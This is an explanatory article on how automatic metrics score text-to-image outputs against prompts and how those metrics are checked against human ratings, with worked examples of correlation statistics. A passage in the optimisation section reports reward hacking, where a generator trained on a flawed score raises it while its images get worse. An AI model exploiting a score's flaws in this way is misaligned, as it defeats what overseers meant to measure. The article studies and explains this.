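# Testing automatic text-to-image metrics against human judgments of composition

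## How automatic metrics score an image against its prompt

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Researchers can pay people to judge how well the pictures match their prompts, but this is expensive and the results are hard for other groups to reproduce. Researchers therefore rely on automatic metrics. A metric is any procedure that takes an image and its prompt and returns a score, from a one-line formula to a large vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input) used as a judge. Researchers trust metrics mainly because their scores correlate with the ratings that people give to the same images.

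Most of these metrics aim to measure faithfulness, meaning how well an image shows what its prompt describes, regardless of how attractive it is. Many papers call this "alignment". In *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hartwig, Engel and colleagues (2024) distinguish "compositional quality" from "general image quality" and point out that neither guarantees the other, so a photorealistic picture can fail to match its prompt, and a picture with every requested object in place can look artificial.

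### One prompt, several wrong images

A generator given the prompt "a red cube to the left of two blue balls" might return a blue cube to the left of two red balls. The image contains a cube, two balls, both colours and the correct spatial arrangement, but the colours are on the wrong objects. Attaching each attribute to the right object is called binding, so this mistake is a binding error.

A generator can make other mistakes with the same prompt. If it puts the red cube to the right of the two blue balls, it has got a relation wrong. Relations are how objects stand to each other, in space ("left of") or in action ("feeding"). If it shows three blue balls instead of two, it has made a counting error. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the generators of that time were good at common objects and colours but weak at counting, spatial relations and scenes with several objects.

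A useful metric should score the faithful picture clearly higher than any of the wrong ones. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how it computes the score.

### CLIPScore: comparing two vectors

CLIPScore began as a metric for image captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to judge machine-written captions without collecting human-written ones for comparison, and text-to-image researchers later put the prompt in the caption's place. The metric runs on CLIP, a model whose developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, and each turns its input into a single vector, an embedding, of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of true pairs and lowered it for mismatched pairs. With c for the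 embedding of the text and v for that of the image, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 in practice, and the factor stretches that range to about 0 to 1. The same score can still mean different things for different kinds of image. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) remark in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is fairly low for realistic images but fairly high for pixel art.

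CLIP tends to match images to prompts as if the prompts were bags of words, meaning sets of words with no order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* by pairing photographs with a correct caption and a swapped one. For a photograph of a crouched cat and an open door, the swapped caption called the cat open and the door crouched. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 62% of 28,748 such cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the captions differed by a swapped spatial relation ("the dog is behind the tree" against "the tree is behind the dog"), it scored the correct one higher 56% of the time.

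They attribute this to the training task, in which CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from among many others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the word order of the captions in two standard image-retrieval datasets and found that most models still matched captions to images almost as well as before. If a model can do the task by knowing only which things are present, training does little to make it learn which attribute goes with which thing.

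Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, identified more exactly where the information is lost. They used captions very close to the example here, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and its swapped version. On three sets of synthetic two-object scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time. They then trained linear classifiers on each embedding alone to identify the colour of a named object. On new scenes of coloured shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% of the time from the text embedding. So both embeddings contain the information about which object is red, but it is lost when they are compared by cosine similarity. Applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings recovered part of it.

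This doesn't help anyone using CLIPScore as it stands, because the cosine is the score. Both sets of experiments varied the caption for a fixed image, whereas evaluating a generator means scoring different images against a fixed prompt. But both cases use the same comparison, so the blue cube with its red balls should score about as well as the faithful picture. A third ball may not change the score much either, since CLIP is also poor at counting, as Hu and colleagues note.

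### Scorers that learn from human choices

A second family starts from people's choices between images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rate images for their match to the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and then rank the four to nine images of each prompt in order of preference. That gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. ImageReward combines features of the text and the image inside one network, which puts out a single number f(T, x) for prompt T and image x. Training minimises

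loss = −log σ(f(T, better image) − f(T, worse image))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the image that people preferred gets the clearly higher number.

PickScore comes from a web application in which people typed prompts of their own, received two images and picked one or declared a tie. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, used 583,747 of these examples to retrain CLIP. The Human Preference Score, or HPS, has a similar history: for its second version Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, retrained CLIP on 645,090 choices from hired annotators. Both keep CLIP's two separate encoders and multiply the resulting vectors:

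PickScore = text embedding · image embedding × T, with T a constant that CLIP learned in training

HPS v2 = text embedding · image embedding × 100

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model that processes the prompt and image together. A small network then turns the model's features into the score. *HPSv3* was trained on 1.17 million comparisons.

None of these scorers targets faithfulness alone. The annotators for HPSv3 chose images based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. Wu and colleagues had their annotators balance the match to the prompt against visual quality, and they acknowledge that the two sometimes conflict. A preference-trained scorer may well rank an attractive swapped image above a drab faithful one, and it may be correctly predicting what a person would choose. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that their own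 metric, PickScore, often selects a more pleasing image than plain CLIP does, sometimes when that image is less faithful to the prompt.

A metric's design matters as well as its training data. PickScore and HPS v2 still encode the prompt and the image as one vector each before comparing them, and CLIP loses binding with this same design. ImageReward and HPSv3 combine text and image earlier, so in principle their scores can reflect the colour of the cube in particular. They will do so only if enough of the human choices in the training data depended on such details, and collecting more votes may not help. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference scorer on about five million votes, yet they describe preference data as largely failing to capture whether an image includes every requested object,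 because this seldom decides a vote.

The training loss compares two images for the same prompt and depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding any constant that depends on the prompt to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. If an image of a cube scores higher than an image of a cathedral, the cube image is not necessarily the better picture.

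### TIFA and DSG: splitting the prompt into questions

Question-based metrics break the prompt into questions, have a vision-language model answer them using the image, and count the right answers. TIFA established this approach, and the later Gecko metric also uses it. The vision-language model is the metric's backend, and researchers can replace it with a better one without changing the rest of the procedure.

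In TIFA a language model, originally GPT-3, first pulls the elements out of the prompt. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" these are dog, wet, standing, beach, next to and ocean. It then writes two questions for each element, one that a faithful image would answer with "yes" ("Is the dog wet?") and one whose answer is the element itself ("Is the dog wet or dry?"). A second language model tries to answer every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA discards those on which the two models disagree. When Hu and colleagues inspected 1,000 of the surviving questions, they judged only seven unreasonable. The backend then looks at the image, and the score is the share of N questions that it answers as expected:

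TIFA = (1/N) × Σ 1[backend's answer to question i = expected answer to question i]

The symbol 1[...] stands for 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they do not.

Everything now hangs on how the questions read. Suppose that the language model takes the cube prompt apart too thoroughly and produces this list:

- Is there a cube?
- Are there balls?
- Is there anything red?
- Is there anything blue?
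- Are there exactly two balls?
- Is the cube to the left of the balls?

A backend that makes no mistakes will answer "yes" to all six questions about the swapped picture, which shows a blue cube and red balls. The picture gets full marks because the list covers the objects and the colours but not which object has which colour. Replacing the third and fourth questions with "Is the cube red?" and "Are the balls blue?" lowers the score to four out of six. The table shows both lists applied to the pictures described above, again assuming the backend makes no mistakes.

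| Image | Colours and objects in separate questions | Colour questions that name the object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube left of two blue balls (faithful) | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Blue cube left of two red balls (binding error) | 6/6 | 4/6 |
| Red cube right of two blue balls (relation error) | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Red cube left of three blue balls (counting error) | 5/6 | 5/6 |

TIFA's method treats "wet" and "dog" as separate elements, so a question about the adjective tests binding only when the language model includes the noun in it. TIFA's question about the wet dog does include the noun.

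In the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), Cho and colleagues have a language model break the prompt into small units of fixed form. An object stands alone (cube), an attribute comes with its object (cube, red), and a relation comes with both of its objects (cube, balls, left of). Each unit becomes one yes/no question, so a question about redness always includes the object that should be red. They also wanted to avoid duplicate questions, which give one part of the prompt extra weight. For the prompt "A chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA generated both "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?". On 30 prompts that experts checked by hand, 65% of TIFA's questions were unique, compared with 98% of DSG's.

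DSG also records which questions depend on which. "Is the cube red?" makes sense only if there is a cube, yet backends will often answer it regardless. Cho and colleagues give cases in which a model denies that there is a cube in the image and then affirms that the cube is made of denim. DSG therefore counts a dependent question as "no" whenever the question above it gets a "no". With aᵢ equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rule amounts to

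DSG = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ × (product of aⱼ over all questions j on which question i depends)

If an image has two blue balls but no cube, the question about whether there is a cube fails. The rule then also counts the questions about the cube's colour and position as failed, so the image scores three out of six. Without the rule, a backend could wrongly return "yes" for those two questions and raise the score to five out of six.

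Naming the object works only if the name picks out one thing. If the prompt were "a red cube to the left of a blue cube", the answer to "Is the cube red?" would be yes for one cube and no for the other, and a picture with the colours swapped could pass. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case. Given a prompt about someone who talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily, DSG produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", whose answers cannot show who is doing what in which mood.

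### VQAScore: one question for the whole prompt

Lin and colleagues respond by not splitting the prompt at all. Their metric, VQAScore, inserts the full text into a fixed question and takes the probability that the backend assigns to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

VQAScore doesn't use a list of questions, so it can't leave out a question about the link between the cube and its colour. TIFA and DSG also count every "yes" the same, whereas VQAScore can return 0.55 for a hesitant "yes" and 0.98 for a confident one. This requires a backend that gives access to its probabilities as well as its text.

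The backend alone must now detect the swap, and Lin and colleagues thought that its architecture would matter. In many vision-language models, the image comes before the question, so the question cannot influence how the model processes the image. They built their own backend, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the image and question influence each other. It uses a CLIP image encoder, even though the metric is meant to overcome CLIP's weakness. This choice makes more sense given Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's image embeddings contain the binding information, which is lost in the cosine comparison.

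Unlike DSG, VQAScore doesn't identify the errors in a picture. A DSG score of four out of six comes with the two failed questions, so a developer can see that the colours are wrong. A VQAScore of 0.2 shows only that something is wrong. The formula also doesn't require a picture with three errors to score lower than a picture with one, because neither picture matches the prompt, and a backend may reasonably give "Yes" a low probability for both.

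Mistakes by the backend model affect both DSG and VQAScore. If the model answers "yes" to "Is the cube red?" because something nearby is red, DSG will give the swapped picture a perfect score, and VQAScore will probably score it too high as well.

### Measuring generators and optimising images

People use these scores in two ways. The first is to compare image generators by averaging the scores of each one's images. TIFA's benchmark averages over 4,081 prompts, and HPS v2's over 3,200. Nobody looks at an image's score before deciding whether to include it.

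The other use is optimisation, where the score determines which images are made or shown. In the milder form, best-of-n, a generator makes n candidates for a prompt and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Xu and colleagues show the top images that different scorers picked from 64 candidates, and Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 to keep the best image in each round of an iterative process. The stronger form changes the generator itself. Xu and colleagues propose ImageReward as both a metric and a training signal, with a method that adjusts the generator's weights to raise the ImageReward score. By 2026 this use had spread to question-based scoring. Ban and colleagues train generators on a preference score together with a DSG-style checklist of 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts.

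Optimising with a metric requires more accuracy than measuring with it, because a comparison of averages can be correct despite many individual errors. Suppose that two generators swap colours equally often and that the metric uses the careless question list from the table. It overrates both by the same amount, so the comparison between them is still correct. Now suppose the same metric chooses among eight candidates for the cube prompt. It doesn't detect the swapped colours, so if the backend miscounts the balls in the faithful picture, the swapped picture gets the higher score and is chosen. Candidates for one prompt also tend to resemble each other, so the metric has to get small differences right, with no other prompts over which its errors could cancel.

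If a generator is trained on a metric that gives full marks to images with swapped colours, the training won't correct the swaps. Over thousands of updates, the generator will move towards any kind of image that the metric overrates. Raising a score by exploiting its flaws, instead of by achieving what it was meant to measure, is called reward hacking. Ban and colleagues encountered it when they trained on preference scores alone, and the score kept rising after the images had begun to get worse.

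Researchers decide which metrics to trust through meta-evaluation, which means testing a metric, usually by comparing its scores with human judgments. In a typical study, people rate a set of images, the metric scores the same images, and a statistic measures how closely the two agree. The images are nearly always ordinary ones, so the result bears most directly on using the metric for measurement. Developers then use the same metrics to select images and train generators, which raises the question of whether good agreement on ordinary images predicts that a metric will stay reliable on images selected or optimised to score highly.

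## Collecting the human ratings

A meta-evaluation judges a metric by how closely it matches human ratings. Those ratings depend on which prompts researchers use, which generators make the images, how many people rate each image and what question the raters answer. Changing only the question can change which of two generators people judge more faithful.

### TIFA160 and GenAI-Bench

To test TIFA, Hu and colleagues took 160 prompts from their benchmark, which draws on photo captions and earlier prompt collections. They generated one image per prompt with each of five models: minDALL-E, VQ-Diffusion and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Two people rated each of the 800 images from 1 to 5 in answer to the question "Does the image match the text?", and each image's score was the average of its two ratings. Other researchers call this dataset TIFA160.

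The guidelines told raters to ignore image quality and consider how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong. Objects mattered more than attributes, relations and activities, and when an object was missing, its attributes and relations counted as missing too. For the prompt "a red cube beside two blue balls", an image with the colours swapped should therefore score higher than one with no cube. This rule is reasonable, but it makes binding errors count for less than missing objects in the human ratings, so a metric that penalized swapped colours more heavily would seem to agree less with people.

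In *GenAI-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) worked on a larger scale and took more care over the prompts. Graphic designers who use image generators in their work supplied 1,600 prompts, sometimes using ChatGPT to think of variants. They were told to avoid celebrities, copyrighted characters and anything subjective. Li and colleagues contrast this with T2I-CompBench, an earlier benchmark whose prompts came mostly from ChatGPT. One of those prompts describes a butterfly's wings as "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal", which nobody can check against an image.

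About half of the designers' prompts involve only objects, attributes, scenes and simple relations. The rest add counting, comparison, negation or similar demands. Images from DALL-E 3, the highest-rated generator, averaged 4.3 out of 5 on the simpler prompts and 3.4 on the harder ones. With simple prompts alone, most of its images would have scored near the top of the scale, so there would have been few differences in ratings to test a metric against.

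Three people rated each image on a five-point scale with these descriptions: 1 for no match at all, 2 for significant discrepancies, 3 for several minor discrepancies, 4 for a few minor discrepancies and 5 for an exact match. The descriptions don't specify whether swapped colours are a significant or minor discrepancy, so each rater had to decide.

Li and colleagues report 38,400 ratings for ten generators. If all ten had received every prompt, there would be 1,600 × 10 × 3 = 48,000. The difference comes from the four video generators, which received only 800 prompts each:

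- Six image generators: 1,600 × 6 × 3 = 28,800 ratings
- Four video generators: 800 × 4 × 3 = 9,600 ratings

The paper's larger total of over 80,000 ratings includes a separate set of 43,200 for ranking images generated from the same prompt. It also lists 2,400 ratings for TIFA160, but two ratings for each of 800 images make 1,600.

Both studies measured how well their raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

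alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. TIFA160 reached 0.67, and GenAI-Bench reached 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos. The small gap is weak evidence of which protocol is better, because alpha also depends on the images. If nearly all of them deserve the same rating, raters would rarely disagree by chance, so even small differences between raters lower alpha.

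The number of raters also limits how finely the average rating can separate images. Two ratings on a five-point scale have only nine possible averages, and three have thirteen, so many images tie.

### Gecko's four ways of asking

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked raters four kinds of question about the same images. Their prompts, ratings and metric are all called Gecko.

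The researchers used about 2,000 prompts in two sets. For the resampled set, they drew 1,000 prompts from the ten datasets behind an earlier benchmark by Cho and colleagues. A language model tagged the skills each prompt called for, so they could include more of the rare ones. They also removed the earlier limit of 200 characters. The skill-based set has 1,000 prompts covering 12 skills and 36 sub-skills. A language model wrote most of them on request, and the researchers checked them by hand. The counting prompts in this set range from "2 cats" through "1 cat and 2 dogs" to comparisons of quantity. Some action prompts swap who does what, as in "A penguin is swimming while a dolphin is diving".

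Four generators made an image for every prompt: Stable Diffusion 1.5, its successor SDXL, and Google's Muse and Imagen. Raters then judged the images using four templates:

- 1–5 rating (a Likert scale): raters answer "How consistent is the image with the prompt?"
- Word-level marking: raters click on the words of the prompt that the image gets wrong.
- Human answers to DSG questions: raters answer the questions that DSG generates from the prompt, in place of its vision-language model.
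- Side-by-side choice: raters see two generators' images for the same prompt and choose the more consistent one.

Every template had an "unsure" option, and three people completed each task. Forty raters spent 2,675 hours giving about 108,000 answers. That total matches the design. With three raters per task, 8,000 images and three templates give 72,000 answers, and six pairs of generators on 2,000 prompts give another 36,000. Each answer took about 90 seconds on average, compared with about 35 seconds in GenAI-Bench.

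The table shows how well the raters agreed, based on the alphas that Wiles and colleagues report. Each figure is an average across the four generators, or across the six pairs of generators for the side-by-side template. The lowest and highest alphas are in brackets.

| Template | Resampled prompts | Skill-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level marking | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
| Human answers to DSG questions | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
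| 1–5 rating | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| Side-by-side choice | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two detailed templates, word-level marking and DSG questions, are more reliable than the others. This is clear for the skill-based prompts, but for the resampled ones, DSG questions appear more reliable than 1–5 ratings only because of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose 1–5 ratings had an alpha of only 0.36. For Muse and SDXL, raters agreed more on the 1–5 scale than on the questions.

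Between 30% and 37% of the ratings on the DSG questions were "unsure", a category that included questions raters called subjective. On the skill-based prompts, only 2% to 4% of the 1–5 ratings were "unsure".

### What happens to a binding, relation or counting error

On a 1–5 scale, the picture of a blue cube to the left of two red balls might get a 3, and so might a picture with the right colours but a third ball. The scores would not distinguish the two errors. Wiles and colleagues found that counting and complex language were the hardest skills when measured by word-level marks and DSG questions, but many other skills looked just as hard on the 1–5 scale. People also use the scale differently. Three raters who all saw something wrong with an image for "The raccoon holds the cat" gave it 2, 3 and 4.

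Word-level marking shows where the error is, but the penalty depends on how many words a rater marks. Suppose the score is the share of words left unmarked, and the prompt is "a red cube to the left of two blue balls", which has ten words. If the cube is on the wrong side, one rater may mark only "left", for a score of 9/10, and another may mark "to the left of", for 6/10. If the colours are swapped, a rater may mark just the two colours or the two nouns as well. If the number of balls is wrong, raters usually mark one word, "two", but other errors of quantity have no obvious word to mark. For "Some shirts and some pizzas. There are more shirts than pizzas", Gecko's raters agreed that the quantity of shirts was wrong, yet they marked different words.

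With DSG questions, the penalty no longer depends on how a rater clicks. If the questions are good, the swapped colours again score 4/6 and the relation and counting errors 5/6. People can answer such questions consistently. When Hu and colleagues had annotators answer 1,029 of TIFA's multiple-choice questions about 126 images, alpha was 0.88, against 0.67 for their 1–5 ratings.

Badly generated questions distort the scores even when humans answer them. For the prompt "A church without a steeple", DSG generated questions about whether there is a church, whether the church has a steeple and whether the steeple is missing. A faithful picture fails the second question and a picture with a steeple fails the third, so both score two out of three. Wiles and colleagues show the effect on real ratings of four images for "A bridge with no cars on it". On a scale from 0 to 1, all four images scored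 1 under word-level marking. The 1–5 ratings, converted to the same scale, gave three of them 1 and the fourth 0.87. Human answers to the DSG questions gave those three 0.5 and the fourth 0.67.

A question list can also leave something out. For "A wood carving of an owl", DSG's questions covered an owl, a wood carving and the carving's material, but not whether the carving was of an owl. An image of a live owl next to a wood carving of a bear would pass. Raters could agree perfectly on the answers, so a high alpha doesn't show that the questions are good.

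Side-by-side choices record only which picture the rater chose, not the errors in either one. If one picture has swapped colours and the other has an extra ball, the rater must decide which mistake is worse. The choice also cannot show that both pictures are wrong.

### When the template changes the winner

Wiles and colleagues compared each pair of generators with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether ratings for the same prompts differ systematically. They accepted a difference only at p < 0.001. On the skill-based prompts, all four templates gave the same result for five of the six pairs. For the sixth, raters favoured Muse over SDXL on three templates, but their side-by-side choices showed no significant difference.

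On the resampled prompts, the templates contradicted each other for every pair that included Imagen. The table shows which generator each template favoured.

| Pair | Word-level marking | 1–5 rating | DSG questions | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen and Muse | Muse | No difference | No difference | Imagen |
| Imagen and SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | No difference | Imagen |
| Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Imagen | Imagen |

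Raters scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 as more faithful than Imagen on a 1–5 scale, but favored Imagen when they compared the same images side by side. Uncertainty may partly explain the difference. On these prompts, raters were unsure in 44% of word-level ratings and 20% of 1–5 ratings for Imagen, compared with 13% and 10% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The choice of prompts also affects which model ranks first. SDXL had the highest average rating on the resampled prompts and Muse had the highest on the skill-based ones, whether raters used the 1–5 scale, word-level marks or DSG questions.

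The templates also disagree about individual images. Wiles and colleagues compared ratings given to one image at a time with side-by-side votes. The image with the better rating won the vote 71% of the time for word-level marks and 1–5 ratings and 72% for DSG questions, even though they included only prompts on which raters agreed fairly well. A metric that exactly reproduced people's average 1–5 ratings would therefore predict only about 71% of their direct choices between two images of the same prompt. A coarse scale probably explains some of the gap, since two images can get the same rating when one is visibly closer to the prompt.

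### Dropping prompts that divide the raters

Some prompts are hard to judge with any template. To rate an image for "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", a person has to know what this Scottish soft drink looks like, and people have different ideas of "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues therefore defined a subset of "reliable prompts". They kept a prompt only if disagreement was below half of the highest level they observed for every generator and absolute template. They also removed cases where all the 1–5 ratings were "unsure". This left 531 resampled prompts and 725 skill-based ones.

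The side-by-side choices played no part in this filtering, so they can be used to check it. Their average alpha rose modestly after filtering. On the resampled prompts, it went from 0.45 to 0.47. On the skill-based prompts, the figures for the six pairs average 0.55 before filtering and 0.62 after, although the paper's main text gives 0.49 and 0.54.

Filtering was more helpful for comparing generators. On the reliable skill-based prompts, all four templates agreed about every pair of generators. When Wiles and colleagues combined both reliable sets, no template contradicted another. But on the 531 resampled prompts alone, word-level marks and 1–5 ratings still favoured Stable Diffusion 1.5 over Imagen, while the other two templates still favoured Imagen. This conflict probably disappeared in the combined set because the skill-based prompts outweighed the resampled ones.

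The filter makes the ratings more consistent, but it also removes many of the cases in which binding and relations are difficult, which is a serious drawback for a test of composition. Wiles and colleagues found that in the resampled set, the prompts with the least agreement averaged 173 characters and those with the most averaged 54. In the skill-based set, the averages were 82 and 21. Raters agreed about "a green boat" and "five cats" but disagreed about a prompt that places soup behind a cheese platter, to the left of the wine glasses and below the crackers.

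The rule also discards a prompt if raters disagree strongly about just one generator's image. Raters may disagree because the prompt is vague, but also because the image is only partly right. A metric used to choose among several candidates will often have to score partly right images, so a test that excludes them is easier than actual use. Reporting results on both the full set of prompts and the reliable ones would at least show how much a metric's agreement with the raters depends on the filter.

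### Fitting the question to the skill

Researchers can keep a prompt about Irn-Bru by showing the raters a picture of the bottle. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this and other ways of matching the rating method to the skill being evaluated. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three recent generators, with 30 prompts for each comparison.

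Annotators answering yes/no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named products or characters were unsure 63% of the time. Showing them three reference images beside the generated one cut this to 2.5% and raised agreement between annotators (alpha) from 0.47 to 0.57. Alpha rose to 0.64 when they rated similarity on a scale instead of answering yes or no. For text inside an image, alpha was 0.63 with yes/no questions, 0.81 with a 1–5 rating and 0.89 when annotators judged each word separately. For visual defects such as malformed hands, alpha rose from 0.39 with a 1–5 rating to 0.82 when annotators painted over the faulty regions.

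The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ways of judging defects don't overlap, but those for yes/no questions with and without reference images do. Eldesokey and colleagues report that extreme disagreement about defects, defined as a gap of at least 40% of the scoring range, fell from 62% of images to none. But with painting, the score is the share of the image that an annotator marks. Defects usually cover a tiny share, so such a gap would be rare however much annotators disagreed. The fall in unsure answers is more convincing, because it follows directly from giving people the knowledge they lacked.

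With the better-fitting methods, agreement levelled off at about four or five raters. TIFA160 used two raters per image, and GenAI-Bench and Gecko used three.

Eldesokey and colleagues chose yes/no questions for counting, attributes and spatial arrangement without testing alternatives, reasoning that such facts have a yes/no answer. Their example for negation, "Are there no pedestrians in the scene?" for a street with cars but no pedestrians, avoids Gecko's problem. Gecko's results give some support for using yes/no questions, since raters agreed more on DSG questions than on 1–5 ratings for the skill-based prompts. But yes/no answers don't record how large an error is. If the prompt asks for three apples, pictures with four and with nine both get a "no".

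## Measuring agreement between a metric and the ratings

Once people and a metric have scored the same images, researchers use a statistic to summarise how well the two sets of scores match. They have to choose both the statistic and which images to compare with each other. The choice of comparisons often gets less attention, but it can determine whether a metric looks excellent or useless.

### Four statistics for six images

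Suppose two people rate six images, three generated from an easy prompt and three from a hard one, and a metric scores the same images.

| Image | Average human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, image A | 5 | 0.90 |
| Easy prompt, image B | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Easy prompt, image C | 4 | 0.97 |
| Hard prompt, image D | 2 | 0.30 |
| Hard prompt, image E | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Hard prompt, image F | 1 | 0.40 |

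Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line on a graph of ratings against scores. With h for the human rating, m for the metric score, and h̄ and m̄ for their averages over all the images,

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Here h̄ is 3 and m̄ is 0.645. The numerator is 2.57 and the denominator is 2.77, so r is 0.93. Pearson correlation is high when a metric's scores rise linearly with the ratings. It is sensitive to outliers, so one extreme image can produce a high correlation almost by itself.

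Spearman's correlation, ρ, replaces every rating and score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It rewards the right order and ignores how far apart the scores are. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. Images B and E have the same rank in both columns, and the other four are each two places off. That makes Σd² equal to 16 and ρ equal to 0.54.

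Kendall's correlation, τ, works through the images in pairs. A pair is concordant if the metric and the people both put the same image higher, and discordant if they put different images higher. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Six images make 15 pairs. The metric and the ratings order nine pairs the same way (concordant) and six the opposite way (discordant), so Kendall's τ is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. A discordant pair lowers τ by the same amount whether people saw a large difference between the two images or hardly any.

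Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric gets right, here 9 out of 15, or 60%. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, recommend a version that also counts ties. They developed it for machine translation, where a yearly metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has produced much of the research on these statistics. *GenAI-Bench* later adopted it for images.

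The six discordant pairs, AB, AC, BC, DE, DF and EF, are exactly the pairs that share a prompt. Within each prompt, ρ and τ are therefore −1 and pairwise accuracy is zero, despite the high overall Pearson correlation of 0.93. Someone who used this metric to pick the best image for each prompt would get C and F, which are the worst.

### How prompt difficulty raises pooled agreement

All nine concordant pairs compare an image of the easy prompt with an image of the hard one. The metric's scores reflect the difference in difficulty between the prompts, and this raises the statistics above because they measure pooled agreement, which is computed over images of different prompts together. Within-prompt agreement is computed only among images of the same prompt. Researchers usually calculate it for each prompt and then average the results.

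The numerator of Pearson's formula, 2.57, is the sum of two parts. The first, +2.655, comes from the prompts' averages, which are 4.5 and 1.5 for the ratings and 0.94 and 0.35 for the scores. The second, −0.085, comes from how each image's rating and score differ from its own prompt's averages. So the metric's mistakes barely reduce the total. If the metric had returned 0.94 for every image from the easy prompt and 0.35 for every image from the hard one, without using the images at all, its pooled Pearson would have risen to 0.96.

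Translation researchers have built metrics of this kind. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the human rating of a translation from the source sentence alone. The source sentence corresponds to the prompt here, and its translations to the images. On Chinese-to-English data, this model ranked fourth among metrics when all translations were pooled, but joint last when only translations of the same sentence were compared. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 and was not trained on human ratings, rose from seventh to joint first. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that in a later competition the same source-only model had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262, ahead of established metrics such as BERTScore at 0.201, but a within-sentence correlation of zero.

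Perrella and colleagues suspect that good metrics also exploit such patterns. The scores of XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the leaders in the pooled ranking, correlated 0.75 with those of the blind model and 0.65 with the human ratings. They acknowledge that the two models' scores are similar partly because their training data is similar. But they also found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a very long translation a high score, though people rated many of those perfect or nearly perfect. An image metric could similarly raise its pooled agreement by giving low scores to images made from long prompts, since generators tend to make more mistakes on those prompts.

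Pooled agreement can also understate how well a metric chooses among images for the same prompt. The training of ImageReward and PickScore doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so either metric could rank every prompt's images correctly and still have a low pooled correlation.

Some evidence favours pooling. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared 12 combinations of grouping and correlation on six datasets of machine-written text. Pooled Pearson distinguished best between metrics, and its ranking of them changed least when the researchers split the inputs into random halves. This is partly to be expected, because pooling uses far more comparisons. But a stable ranking can still reward metrics for recognising hard prompts, so these results don't answer Perrella and colleagues' objection.

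As a compromise, DiIanni and Deutsch pair up translations of the same sentence, pool the pairs across all sentences, and compute a single Pearson correlation between the differences in human rating and the differences in metric score. This removes differences between sentences but still gives large human preferences more weight than slight ones. For the six images above, this correlation is about −0.98.

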